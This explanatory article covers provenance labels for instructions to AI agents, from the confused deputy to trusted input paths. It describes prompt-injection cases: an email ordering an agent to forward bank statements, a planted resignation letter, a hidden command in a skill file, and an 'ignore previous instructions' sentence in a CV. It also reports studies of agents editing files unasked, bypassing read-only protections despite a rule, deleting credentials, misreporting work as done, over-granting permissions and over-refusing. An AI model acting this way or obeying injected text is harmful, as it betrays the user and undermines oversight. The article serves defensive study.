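# Showing who asked for an action: source labels and the origin of instructions in software

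## Why can a program not tell whose instruction it is following?

A source label is a mark, stored by software or shown on screen, that shows where an instruction, value or action came from. Operating systems, browsers and email programs all use some form of source label. These labels have become more necessary with AI agents, which are language models that can act through tools such as email, a browser or a command line. An agent reads a lot of text that its user did not write, and it can act on any of it.

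Suppose an agent has access to a user's mailbox and bank account, and the user types "pay this morning's invoice from Acme". The agent opens the email and finds an amount and an account number. Further down is a request to send the user's bank statements to an outside address. It doesn't matter here whether Acme or somebody who had broken into Acme's mail wrote that request. The agent cannot ignore the email, because it needs the account number and the user never typed one, but it also cannot follow every instruction in it. The email contains both a value that the user's request needs and an order that the user never gave, and both are in ordinary English.

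The payment and the forwarding of the statements differ in their provenance, which is the record of where a piece of data, an instruction or an action came from and what steps it passed through. The payment began with the sentence the user typed, and only the account number came from the email, whereas the forwarding began with the email itself.

In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) use separate graphs for authority and provenance, which are easy to confuse. The delegation graph records who holds authority and who passed it to whom, from the user down to the tool. The provenance graph records where content came from and where it can flow. In the Acme case, the delegation graph is the same for both actions, because the user gave the agent access to the mailbox and the agent is using it. The two actions differ only in the provenance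 graph. Surapani and colleagues locate the problem where the two graphs overlap. An inbox belongs in both, because the agent needs authority to read it and outsiders write its contents.

### Hardy's compiler

The problem is older than language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, and dates the events to about eleven years earlier.

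Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute. The compiler was stored in a system directory called SYSX, where it wrote statistics about its own use to a file named STAT, a name fixed in its code. It could also write debugging output to a file named by the customer. To let the compiler update STAT, Tymshare had given it a "home files license", which allowed it to write to files in its own directory. That directory also held BILL, the billing information.

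A customer learned the name of the billing file and entered it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system with a request to open the file for writing. The compiler had its licence for SYSX, so every check worked as designed and the operating system opened the file. The debugging output overwrote the billing information, and Tymshare lost it.

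| File | Who chose the name | Whose permission should have counted | Whose permission let the write through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STAT | the compiler's programmers | the compiler's | the compiler's |
| a customer's own debugging file | the customer | the customer's | the customer's |
| BILL | the customer | the customer's (the request would have failed) | the compiler's |

Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds a problem with each. The compiler could reject file names outside the customer's directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could reject anything in SYSX, but that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some people might have a legitimate right to put output there. It could reject BILL, but that was only one of several sensitive files. The debugging code was correct until Tymshare added the licence.

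He attributes the problem to the fact that the compiler "serves two masters". It carries some authority from each and cannot specify which one a given request draws on. This is why it is called a confused deputy, meaning a program with legitimate powers that another party tricks into using them for that party's ends.

The mail agent fits this description closely. It has the user's permission to read bank statements and to send mail, while the email's sender has neither permission. When the agent sends a request to mail the statements, the mail server confirms that this user's agent may send mail, and sends them. If anything, the agent is more exposed than the compiler was, because Hardy's customer could choose only a file name, whereas the email's sender chooses the action, the documents and the recipient.

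### Authority that nobody has to select

Miller, Yee and Shapiro's *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003) gave the name "ambient authority" to the operating system feature that made Hardy's accident possible. A program exercises ambient authority without selecting it. The paper compares this to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens by itself for anyone allowed through. Unix file permissions work this way. A program that calls `open()` supplies a file name but no credential, and the call either succeeds or fails.

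This kind of permission check determines whether the program may perform an action. It receives no information about who wanted the action, so it cannot provide any. The operating system treated the writes to BILL and STAT the same way, as a licensed program writing in its own directory. Miller and colleagues point out that the compiler used access it was supposed to have, but for the wrong purpose, and the request did not include the purpose.

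Tymshare's first remedy was a new system call for "switching hats" that let the compiler declare whose authority it was using. A request to open BILL on the customer's authority would then fail. But some applications soon needed more than two hats, and things other than files also needed protecting. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and carry the permission to use it. A customer who wants debugging output gives the compiler a capability for a file, so the file's name and the permission to use it both come from the customer. A customer with no right to BILL has no capability for it to give.

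Miller and colleagues themselves point out that a program that holds several keys and tries each until one works can still use the wrong one. Separate keys help only if the program keeps track of what each is for, and to do that it needs information about the context in which it received each one. An ordinary program can do this because a programmer can specify which variable holds the customer's key, but a language model has no comparable place to record it.

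### Instructions and data in one stream of text

Databases once had a similar weakness, which has largely been fixed. Programs send queries to a database in a language called SQL. A careless program builds the query by pasting in whatever a visitor typed on a web page, so a visitor can change what the query does by typing a fragment of SQL. This attack is called SQL injection. Parameterised queries prevent it. The programmer writes the query in advance with gaps in it, and the program sends the visitor's text separately as the values for those gaps. The database engine then treats the text as a value, whatever it contains, and never as part of the command.

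An agent's software joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of the email into one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), with no separate place for the email. The language model predicts what comes next from the whole sequence. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that in such a system there is neither data nor instruction, only ever the next token. In his example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a sentence in a CV that says to ignore previous instructions and approve the application. The model may treat that sentence as an instruction.

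Developers put markers around outside text to separate it from the rest of the prompt, which David C reports makes attacks harder. But the markers are part of the same sequence the model predicts from, and they don't stop any part of it from affecting the prediction. A marker therefore works only as often as the model follows it, unlike a placeholder in a parameterised query, which keeps inserted text from running as a command however cleverly it is written.

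Prompt injection is text placed in material that an AI model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. The term dates from 2022. At first the usual attacker was the user, who typed into a chatbot to get around its restrictions. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker other than the user, with no access to the model, plants text where the model will later retrieve it. They demonstrated it on Bing's chat, which then ran on GPT-4, and on applications they built themselves. In Microsoft's Edge browser, where the chat could read the page the user had open, instructions on the page affected the model even when a human reader could not see them.

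That paper already described email as a route for injection, since an attacker can send a message to a chosen person without waiting for anyone to visit a page. Greshake and colleagues also pointed out that an assistant that can both read and send mail could spread an injection from one inbox to the next, as a computer worm does. The models they attacked are long out of date, but the mail agent in the Acme example still has the structure they described, in which outside text enters the same prompt as the user's request.

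### Whether anyone can eliminate it

People who defend such systems now think they can reduce prompt injection but should not expect to eliminate it. David C wrote in December 2025 that it may never be totally mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. He suggests treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy's compiler had an awkward fix, but David C sees none for a language model, and he advises against using one where the system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

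Two weeks later OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) said much the same about the company's own browser agent, calling the problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The admission carries some weight because OpenAI sells the agent and has reason to claim otherwise. OpenAI had trained a language model to search for attacks, and one attack it found is much like the Acme case. The model put an email in a test user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, followed the instructions, and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI then retrained the agent against such attacks, but it expects attackers to keep adapting.

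In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom note that agents inherit a vulnerability to prompt injection from the language models inside them. They recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would probably exclude paying invoices from a live bank account.

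Some researchers have gone further and tried to prove that a complete defence is impossible. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, a preprint by independent researchers, start from the way a model represents text. It turns each token into a list of numbers, a vector, and the word "send" gets the same initial vector whether the user typed it or the email contained it. Suppose someone has to guess from a vector alone whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, and the two are equally common. The lowest error rate anyone can achieve is

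½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of vectors lie. It is 0 if they have the same distribution and 1 if they do not overlap at all. With a TV of 0.9 the best possible guesser is still wrong 5% of the time. Perfect recovery of the source requires no overlap whatever, and the initial vectors do overlap, because instructions and ordinary text share so many words. Pant and colleagues found that between 62% and 82% of the distinct tokens in a collection of system prompts, the standing instructions that developers write, also turned up in users' chat messages.

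This part of the argument is sound, but it is weaker than the word "impossible" suggests. Deeper inside the model, each vector also reflects the text around it, and the paper assumes that trusted and untrusted vectors overlap there. The supporting measurement compares system prompts with chat messages in one small model, and those differ in subject matter as well as in source. The main theorem also concerns a slightly different property, that a model's decisions should not change when somebody rewrites untrusted text in another encoding with the same meaning. A model that forwarded the bank statements every time, however the email phrased the request, would satisfy it. In the paper's tests of five known injection techniques on two small models, both models refused the harmful requests every time. The proof therefore rules out a guarantee but does not show how often a good model will fail.

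*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) shows that no wrapper that rewrites prompts before the model sees them can simultaneously treat similar prompts similarly, leave safe prompts unchanged, and make every output safe. The result does not seem to cover a filter that rejects prompts whose score crosses a threshold, because such a filter does not treat similar prompts similarly.

Neither proof covers a separate program that decides which of the model's tool calls may run. *The Defense Trilemma* is about rewriting prompts, and Pant and colleagues explicitly leave such programs outside their theorem. David C also puts most of his hope in safeguards that do not depend on a language model. He passes on a simple rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing text from some party should drop to that party's privileges. This rule would stop the agent from sending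 out the bank statements. Read strictly, it would also stop the payment, because Acme has no right to pay itself from the user's account, and the agent has to read Acme's email to learn where to send the money. To allow the payment but block the statements, a control needs more information than the fact that an email was involved.

### What this leaves for an interface

The first task is to find the source of each action, which ordinary logs do not show. In a scenario in the Australian Cyber Security Centre guidance, an attacker works through a procurement agent with broad powers, and the audit logs look legitimate because every action ran under the agent's trusted identity. The software around the model has to keep a separate record that labels each instruction and piece of data with its source. In this record, the order to pay comes from the user, the account number from the email, and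 the order to forward the statements from the email alone. The software also needs a rule for labeling anything new that the model produces by combining several inputs (label propagation). Asking the model why it acted is a poor substitute for this record, since the model generates its answer from the same mixed text.

The second task is to show the source so that a person can use it. OpenAI tells users to review confirmation requests carefully and to check that the action is correct. This is hard in the Acme case because the user has just asked for a payment, and a request to send an email with an attachment could look like part of the job, perhaps a proof of payment for Acme. Knowing that the instruction came only from the email would settle the matter. The screen has to show this where the user will notice it, through a channel that the email's sender cannot imitate (a trusted path).

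## When did the user ask for an action, and when did outside data cause it?

A label with only two values, "user" and "data", fails on the Acme payment. If somebody altered the account number in the email, a payment labeled "user" would send the money to a thief. Labeling the payment "data" is no better, because forwarding the bank statements would get the same label.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents, sorts requests by how much the user leaves open. A user can specify the action and every detail, name the action and leave the details to a document, or name no action and defer to whatever the document contains. Attacks succeeded far more often when the user had named no action. But labels apply to actions rather than requests, and one request can lead to several kinds of action. At least six are worth distinguishing.

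| Kind of action | Case in the Acme example | Who asked for it | Where the details came from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit request | The user types the amount and account number, and the agent pays | the user | the user |
| Step the request needs | The agent searches the inbox and opens Acme's email | nobody directly, but the payment depends on it | the user's request |
| Requested action with details from data | The agent pays the amount in the email to the account in the email | the user | the email |
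| Delegated instruction | The user types "do what Acme's email says", and the agent pays a deposit that the email demands | the email's sender, with the user's say-so | the email |
| Induced action | The agent forwards the bank statements | the email's sender alone | the email |
| Agent-initiated action | The agent sets up a monthly payment to Acme | nobody | the agent |

### Author, details and authority

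The label "email" could mean that the email's sender wrote the instruction, supplied some detail of it, or had the authority to order the action. Software can get one of these facts right and another wrong.

The details of an action need sources of their own. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026), a classification of prompt injections, separates attacks that change which actions an agent takes from attacks that change only the content of an action. If a user asks for a summary of an unpaid invoice, a planted instruction could make the agent pay the invoice or report its total as $50 instead of $500. The paper also notes that a payment the user expected can still go to an account the user never authorized. Some details come from neither the user nor the data. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes models that fill in the gaps in an underspecified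 request while controlling side effects. In the Acme case, the agent may have to guess which of the user's accounts to pay from.

Authority is harder to see, because it doesn't depend on the text of the instruction. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested this with 4,200 pairs of work emails. The emails in each pair differed only in one clause, which in one version was a claim that the assistant already had permission to reply. They gave each email to a mail agent under two user prompts, one for a summary only and one for replies, and whether a reply was right depended on the prompt.

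Llama 3.3 70B, now an old model, replied over 97% of the time when the user had asked for replies. It also replied to about half the emails when the user had asked only for a summary (54.0% with the claim of permission, 49.8% without). SecAlign, a version that researchers had trained to resist prompt injection, did worse, replying to 88.2% and 85.1% in the same two cases. The system prompt allowed replies that matched verifiable company policy, which partly justifies replying to emails that cited a policy, but not to those that cited nothing.

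### Inducing an action and authorizing it

*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) has the clearest statement of the difference between causing an action and permitting it. Let *c* be an action that the agent proposes, *O* some text that a tool has returned, such as an email, and *U* the user's request. Then

Induced(*c*, *O*) ⇏ Permitted<sub>*U*</sub>(*c*)

The email can cause the agent to propose an action without giving it permission to take that action. Permission must come from the user's request and the legitimate steps the agent has already taken to carry it out. A violation is an action that runs without permission, and a successful prompt injection is a violation that outside text caused.

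In this paper, "induced" covers anything that outside text prompts, including actions the user would permit, whereas in the table above it covers only actions that the user's request did not call for. The broad sense is useful because it keeps readers from treating outside influence as proof of an attack. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The agent has to search for the file, so the search result affects what it sends. The paper calls this runtime instantiation, which means that outside information fills in the details of a permission the user has already given. If the search result also contains an instruction to send a copy to an outside address, obeying it would add a recipient the user never approved, which the paper calls authority expansion.

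The same value can be data in one place and part of an instruction in another. An email address is data in a contact list, but part of an instruction in a line telling the agent to forward the report to that address. An invoice is harder to classify because it is itself a request to pay a certain sum into a certain account. Acme's account number is part of an instruction from Acme, and it is also the information the user sent the agent to find. Only the user's request, which names the invoice, can settle which description applies, because the wording of the email can't.

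### Does the action follow from the request?

The obvious test of whether an action is permitted is whether it follows from the user's request. This test correctly rules out sending the bank statements anywhere, since paying an invoice doesn't require it. It works less well in other cases.

A user who types "why haven't we paid Acme?" may want an explanation or may be hinting that the agent should pay. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 real sessions with coding agents, cut each one partway, and had a language model continue it in the user's place, asking only "how" and "why" questions. The simulated user never asked for a change, but Kimi K3 edited, created or deleted files in 31 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. When the simulated user asked how feasible something was, DeepSeek V4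 Pro answered that it was fully feasible and already done.

A model acting as judge produced those counts. A human who checked ten of the transcripts disagreed with three of its verdicts because the edits changed only comments or documents. After weighting, the human check supported only 55% of the judge's positive verdicts. Lim and Neo keep the strict count because their rule covers any edit. The number of edits a user would object to may be much lower, but ten transcripts are too few to estimate by how much.

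An action can also follow from the user's request without being permitted. In another of Lim and Neo's tests, the task required a change to a read-only file, and the three models tried to get around the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions. The agents could reasonably have taken the error for a fault, so Lim and Neo repeated the test with a project rule that plainly forbade editing such files, though the task still required the edit. Two of the models then never tried to get around the protection, but Kimi K3 still did in 13 sessions.

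A colleague's email causes the opposite problem. Suppose someone in accounts has written to the user, "hold off on Acme, they've billed us twice". Holding off contradicts the user's request to "pay this morning's invoice", yet most users would want the agent to stop, or at least to mention the email. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that most instructions in outside text are harmless and often necessary, such as a notice on a checkout page to log in first. They built 60 tasks that each depend on at least one such instruction. ProtectAI and PIGuard, two filters meant to catch planted instructions, could not reliably distinguish the helpful ones from the malicious ones and reduced the agents' success rate to near zero.

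The hardest case is a delegated to-do list. The user types "do everything on my to-do list", and a stranger who has gained access to the list has added a line about sending bank statements to an outside address. Read literally, the request covers that action, and delegation is generally legitimate. In an example from Chang and colleagues, a document contains a sentence about sending the completed report to a given address. That sentence is just content if the user wants a summary, but it is a command if the user wants the agent to carry out the document's instructions. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* sets aside the extreme case, in which a user tells an agent to follow whatever some outside text contains.

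The to-do list is a less extreme case, because the user presumably meant only the lines that they and their colleagues had written. Software can respect this only if it records an author for each line rather than a single source for the whole file. It also can't rely on the model to sort the lines. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found that when one message contained several requests, permission for one was wrongly extended to another in up to 65% of cases.

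### Why trust in a source is not enough

Chang and colleagues explain why an agent can't avoid these problems by obeying only trusted sources. An attacker may be able to write into a trusted source. For instance, if a company's system treats all internal mail as trusted, a malicious employee can send an instruction under that label. They also describe an attack on a "skill", a file of instructions that an agent loads to learn a task. The attacker took a legitimate security skill from OpenAI's curated collection and added a command in invisible characters. When the user invoked the skill in Claude, the hidden command was loaded with the rest of the file.

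Their other reason applies even when the source is honest. Any authority the user delegates to a source stays within the user's task and the system's policy. The user trusts Acme to state what Acme is owed, but that doesn't let Acme decide where the user's bank statements go, even for a well-meant purpose such as a credit check. The label "from Acme, a trusted contact" would be true of both the account number and the order to forward the statements, but it would be misleading about the order.

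### Actions nobody asked for

The agent made the monthly payment in the table because it did more than the user wanted, not because of an outside instruction. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes a study in which people supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's stated goals and seven went beyond them. The seven included unrequested actions, such as calling the airport, and unrequested reading, such as looking through bank activity to help with a trip budget.

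Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *OVERACT*, measure the reading. They define "proactive over-authorization" as an expansion of what the agent does beyond what the user's words explicitly entail. For each request they identify the smallest set of tools that would satisfy it, and where two sets are equally small they take the one that exposes fewer categories of personal data. The score is

scope inflation ratio = tools the agent called ÷ tools in the smallest sufficient set

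A request to check a balance needs one tool, so an agent that also fetches the transaction history and the card details scores 3.

Zhang and colleagues ran seven models on 720 requests in eight areas, including banking, healthcare and email. Average ratios ranged from 1.18 for DeepSeek-v3 to 2.39 for DeepSeek-v4-Pro, and the models together averaged about 0.7 unnecessary calls per request. DeepSeek-v3 also missed about a fifth of the tools it needed, so its low ratio doesn't really show restraint. Precise requests led to almost no unnecessary calls, while vague ones led to a ratio of 2.7.

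Some of that last difference comes from the benchmark's design. The vague requests reword precise ones and keep the same smallest set, so the benchmark counts a checking balance as a full answer to "Give me an update on my finances." An agent that adds the savings balance gets a worse score for what many people would call a better answer. Zhang and colleagues do distinguish what the user's words cover from what the user would want and from what a company's policy permits, and claim to measure only the first.

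People also rated 340 of the extra calls, judging 71.2% unwanted, 17.0% neutral and 11.8% wanted. The unwanted share was 93.3% for precise requests and 63.9% for vague ones, so the literal standard is too strict, but most of the extra calls were still unwanted. Even with written rules, two trained annotators disagreed about what 22 of the original 240 requests covered, usually over whether a request included related data, and in three cases over whether a preparatory step counted as part of it.

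Actions that change something can do more damage. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts an action as overeager if the prompt did not authorize it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either altered something or read from a location listed as sensitive. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder, and three of the four agents tested delete the only copy of a set of production credentials along with the rubbish. Claude Code overstepped in 0.0% of runs when the prompt stated what it was allowed to touch, and in 17.1% when the prompt did not. Real users seldom write such statements, so the higher figure is probably more relevant.

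### The categories a label needs

A label can manage with fewer than six kinds of action. If every detail carries its own source, an explicit request and a requested action with details from data can share a category, and the steps that a request needs can join them. That leaves four possible answers to the question of who asked:

- The user asked for the action, or the request cannot be carried out without it.
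- The user told the agent to follow a particular source, and the instruction is in that source.
- The instruction is only in an outside source.
- The agent chose the action itself.

These categories seem hard to merge any further. If delegated instructions counted as the user's own, the stranger's line in the to-do list would appear to be the user's request, and if they counted as outside instructions, every item the user had written on the list would look suspect. Agent-initiated actions cannot be attributed to the user or to Acme, because neither asked for a monthly payment.

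When it is unclear whether the user asked for a step or the agent chose it, the software should attribute the step to the agent. An agent that bypasses a file's protection will tend to describe this as necessary, and a user who sees "the agent chose this" can still approve it. The label also needs an "unknown" value for cases like a shared list with no record of who wrote each line. Without it, the software would have to guess, and wrongly guessing "user" would hide the actions that most need a second look.

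None of the four categories shows whether an action is safe. The colleague's "hold off on Acme" and the order to forward the bank statements are both instructions found only in an outside source, and their labels would differ only in the sender's name. The user knows the colleague and can decide in a second or two which instruction to follow.

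## How do operating systems and browsers tell a user's input from a program's?

Operating systems and browsers had to solve a simpler version of this problem long before AI agents existed. A program running under a user's account can open the user's files and draw on the user's screen, so the account alone does not distinguish the program from the person. Trusted code that reads the keyboard and mouse directly can tell a physical key press from one that a program generated, so the system can require a physical key press for its most sensitive decisions.

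### Ctrl-Alt-Del and the secure desktop

A password-stealing program can display a perfect copy of the Windows sign-in screen. Users can't detect the fake by looking at it, so they need a trusted path, a channel to trusted code that other programs can neither imitate nor alter. On Windows, that path begins with Ctrl-Alt-Del. Microsoft's *Initializing Winlogon* describes how the Winlogon process registers this key combination as it starts, so that no other program can claim it first. When a user presses the keys, Winlogon switches the screen to its own desktop, a separate set of windows with its own access rules. The fake sign-in screen stays on a different desktop.

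After pressing Ctrl-Alt-Del, a user can be confident that Windows drew the password box, but Windows has no evidence of who is typing until it checks the password. Microsoft lets administrators drop the requirement to press the keys because some people with physical impairments find this hard. Its *Interactive logon* documentation warns that dropping the requirement leaves users open to programs that intercept passwords.

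Windows also uses a protected desktop for what Microsoft calls an elevation prompt, where the user must approve a program's request for administrator rights. Microsoft's *User Account Control* documentation lists two attacks on prompts that appear on the ordinary desktop. A malicious program can draw a fake prompt to collect a password, or it can hide the real cursor and draw a false one some distance away, so that the real cursor is over "Allow" when the false one is over something harmless.

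By default, Windows therefore shows the prompt on the secure desktop, where only trusted processes under SYSTEM, the operating system's own account, can run. A program with the user's privileges cannot click "Allow" there or change the wording. A click there shows that the answer did not come from one of the user's ordinary programs, though not that the user read the prompt.

The secure desktop also has a weakness that Ctrl-Alt-Del doesn't. Because the computer brings it up rather than the user, a malicious program could dim the screen and draw an imitation. Clicking "Allow" on the imitation would grant nothing, but a password typed into it would go to the attacker. Administrators can prevent this by making Windows require Ctrl-Alt-Del before it accepts an answer, though this is off by default because it is a nuisance.

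### Clicks inside a web page

A script in a web page can generate a click on any button in that page. Browsers therefore give every event, such as a click or a key press, a property called `isTrusted`. It is true if the browser dispatched the event and false if a script created it. Scripts can read the value but can't change it.

For a click, a value of true proves that the click reached the page through the browser and not from a script in the page. A person may still not have made the click, because the browser accepts whatever input the operating system passes to it. A scripted click on a link will usually still follow the link, so an honest page that wants to ignore scripted clicks has to check the flag and reject them itself. The flag doesn't protect the user from a malicious page.

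Browsers keep a record of recent user input, called user activation. When somebody clicks, taps or presses most keys in a page, the browser records the time. For a few seconds afterwards, the page's scripts may do certain things that the browser would otherwise block, such as opening a new window. Opening the window uses up the activation, so a page can't use one click to open several advertisements. Browsers apply similar rules to some downloads.

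Here the browser makes the decision and the page can't overrule it. But the browser checks only that the user recently made a gesture in the page. A click on "next photo" can open an advertisement, because nothing ties the gesture to the action that follows it. *AWare*, a paper on protecting cameras, microphones and similar sensors, describes the same fault in operating system designs that authorize whatever request immediately follows an input event. A malicious application can exploit a click meant for another application by sending its own request first. Web browsers limit this by tying the activation to the page, although an advertiser's script that the page has loaded can use it too.

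### Making the click itself the permission

An operating system can tie a user's gesture to an action by controlling the button that the user presses. *User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) proposed this as an alternative to the two methods that phones then used. Android asked for all of an application's permissions at installation and granted them permanently. The iPhone asked the first time an application tried to use something, often when the user's action had already answered the question. Someone who presses a camera button wants to take a picture, so if a dialog then asks whether the application may use the camera, people mainly learn to dismiss dialogs.

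In this design, an application that needs the camera reserves a space in its window, and a trusted component called a resource monitor draws a camera button there. The paper calls such a button an access control gadget. When the user presses it, the kernel, the core of the operating system, sends the press to the resource monitor and not to the application. The monitor takes one photograph and gives it to the application. The application never controls the camera, so it cannot save the permission and use it later when the camera is pointing at something else. For video or navigation, the press starts a session that ends when the user stops it or closes the application.

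Pressing a gadget counts as consent only if the user could see it and really pressed it. The kernel activates a gadget only after it has been fully visible in the same place for at least 200 milliseconds, and disables it if it moves or is covered. Gadgets are always opaque. Applications cannot generate input for one another, and the kernel draws the cursor itself while it is over a gadget, so an application cannot mislead the user there with a false cursor. A forged gadget is mostly harmless because pressing it grants nothing. By default, an advertisement embedded in another application cannot contain a working gadget, because the user might think the permission was going to the surrounding application.

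This link is much stronger than the one user activation provides. The press identifies the resource, the application that receives it and the moment of use, so the system doesn't need to ask the user separately.

Roesner and colleagues built the design into a research operating system. One of their evaluations used 631 publicly known vulnerabilities in Chrome and Firefox, of which 70 concerned access to things like the user's files, clipboard or camera. By their analysis, the design would have eliminated 36 of these 44 in Chrome and 25 of 26 in Firefox, including all seven in which a page faked the user's input. Most of the exceptions involved harmful content that the user had copied from one application to another, which the gadgets do not inspect. These figures come from comparing bug reports with the design, so they are weaker evidence than attacks on a working system would be.

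They also examined 100 popular Android applications from November 2011 and found 143 uses of such resources. In 62% of these uses, the application needed access only in direct response to a user's action. Ninety-one of the applications needed no other kind of access to do their job, and Roesner and colleagues estimated that scheduled permissions and a few redesigned displays would raise this to 95. The other five had to react to events such as an incoming text message, when the user might not be touching the phone.

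Two online surveys, with 139 and 186 respondents, compared the design with what people already expected. More than 40% of the first group wrongly believed that an application could read the clipboard only when they pasted from it. Most of the second group thought an application could not, and should not be able to, use the camera or send a text before they pressed the relevant button. They were less strict about location. Both groups were mostly men, and neither survey had people use the gadgets, so the results support the claim that the design fits people's expectations, but not that it leads to better decisions.

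### A real click on the wrong thing

Clickjacking showed that verifying a user's click does not establish that the user intended its effect. The attacker's page loads a page from another site inside itself, makes it transparent, and positions it so that the other site's "Confirm" button lies exactly over a harmless-looking button, such as "Play". A user who tries to click "Play" instead clicks "Confirm" on a site where they are already signed in. The click passes every check because a person made it and the browser delivered it with `isTrusted` set to true. This is another confused deputy, since the browser uses the user's authority on one site to carry out an action chosen by the attacker.

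Another version depends on timing. A page gets the user to click rapidly in one spot, perhaps in a game, and triggers a permission dialog whose "Allow" button appears there just before the next click. The dialog is genuine and fully visible, but the user has no time to react to it.

Browsers responded to the transparent page attack by letting sites refuse to appear inside other sites' pages. A site sends the refusal in a header (`X-Frame-Options`, or the newer `frame-ancestors` rule), and the browser enforces it. This works well for a bank, but not for a payment button or comment box that has to appear on other people's pages. Chrome and Firefox responded to the timing attack by adding a short delay before security prompts accept a click. Roesner and colleagues cite both browsers as precedents for their own delay, which they assume is too short to bother anyone in normal use.

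These defences ensure that the user could have seen the right button, but not that the user understood it. Roesner and colleagues give the example of a malicious game of tic-tac-toe that uses real location gadgets as its circles. The player would see each gadget clearly, press it deliberately, and give away their location while thinking only about the game. Roesner and colleagues reply that ordinary prompts are open to the same deception, and that a developer who did this would be showing obvious malice and risking legal action. The first point seems right, but the second offers little reassurance if the developer is anonymous or in another country.

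### When the program at the mouse is the user's own agent

All of these mechanisms are designed on the assumption that only input from programs is suspect. An AI agent that operates the screen breaks this assumption, because the user wants it to click on things. Many browser agents control the browser through its debugging interface, and the browser marks the resulting clicks as trusted because it dispatches them itself. Other agents use the operating system to generate mouse and keyboard input, which the browser treats like any other input.

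Suppose the agent in the Acme case uses a webmail page. It opens a new message, attaches the bank statements and clicks "Send". The page receives a click with `isTrusted` set to true, as it would if the user had clicked. The flag would also be true if the user had asked for the email. The user's only relevant input may have been typing "pay this morning's invoice from Acme", and none of these checks connects that request to the click on "Send".

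Luz (2026) reports in *PromptFiction* that a link could place text in an assistant's prompt and submit it as if the user had written it. The developer has since patched the flaw.

User-driven access control would have particular trouble with agents. Its guarantee depends on the kernel stopping applications from generating input for one another, but an agent that operates the screen has to generate such input. If the kernel made an exception for the agent, a press on the camera button would no longer show that a person wanted a photograph. Without the exception, the user would have to press the button each time. An agent also does much of its work while the user is doing something else, so it is more like the five applications that needed standing access than the other 95.

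The Windows secure desktop gives stronger protection. An agent running with the user's privileges cannot reach it, so it cannot answer an elevation prompt there, and trusted code could in principle use the same protection for a screen that approves the agent's other actions. But the protection depends on how the administrator has set up the machine. A second page of Microsoft's *User Account Control* documentation describes a setting that lets accessibility programs turn off the secure desktop, so that elevation prompts appear on the ordinary desktop instead. A company that gave its agent accessibility status to avoid interruptions would also make it possible for the agent to approve its own requests. And if an agent controls a whole virtual machine from outside, its input arrives through a simulated keyboard and mouse, which Windows inside the virtual machine will normally treat as real.

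### Agents that answer permission dialogs

Agents working on phones already encounter permission dialogs mid-task. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested how they respond, using 67 tasks in five Android applications, such as setting an alarm or creating a calendar event. At the third step of each task, the researchers inserted a dialog made to look like Android's own. Four models each did every task four times, with a different kind of request each time, for 1,072 trials in total.

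One kind of request was for something the task needed, such as notifications for an alarm clock. The other three kinds were for a minor convenience, for something irrelevant, and for sensitive access to support an optional feature, such as microphone access so that the user could stop alarms by voice. There was no attacker, and the stated reasons were mostly plausible. The researchers counted either "Deny" or leaving the decision to the user as the right response to these three kinds, because the user had asked only for an alarm.

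The models granted between 25.6% and 69.2% of requests for permissions that their tasks did not need. The table also shows the effect of two additions to the agent's instructions. One told it to ask itself whether the task required the permission. The other set out the decision in steps and told it to deny anything not strictly necessary. Each cell gives the share of needed permissions granted, followed by the share of unneeded permissions granted.

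| Model | No advice (needed / unneeded) | Short reminder (needed / unneeded) | Step-by-step rule (needed / unneeded) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 67.6% / 25.6% | 34.9% / 2.6% | 16.2% / 0.0% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 74.2% / 26.8% | 68.2% / 15.7% | 27.9% / 0.5% |
| Qwen3-VL | 95.5% / 56.1% | 92.6% / 18.2% | 52.9% / 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% / 69.2% | 94.0% / 22.7% | 31.8% / 0.0% |

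The short reminder worked fairly well for Qwen and Gemini, which still granted nearly everything the task needed. The step-by-step rule almost eliminated unneeded grants, but largely by making the agents refuse permissions. An alarm clock app is of little use without notifications, so a user whose agent kept refusing them would probably remove the rule.

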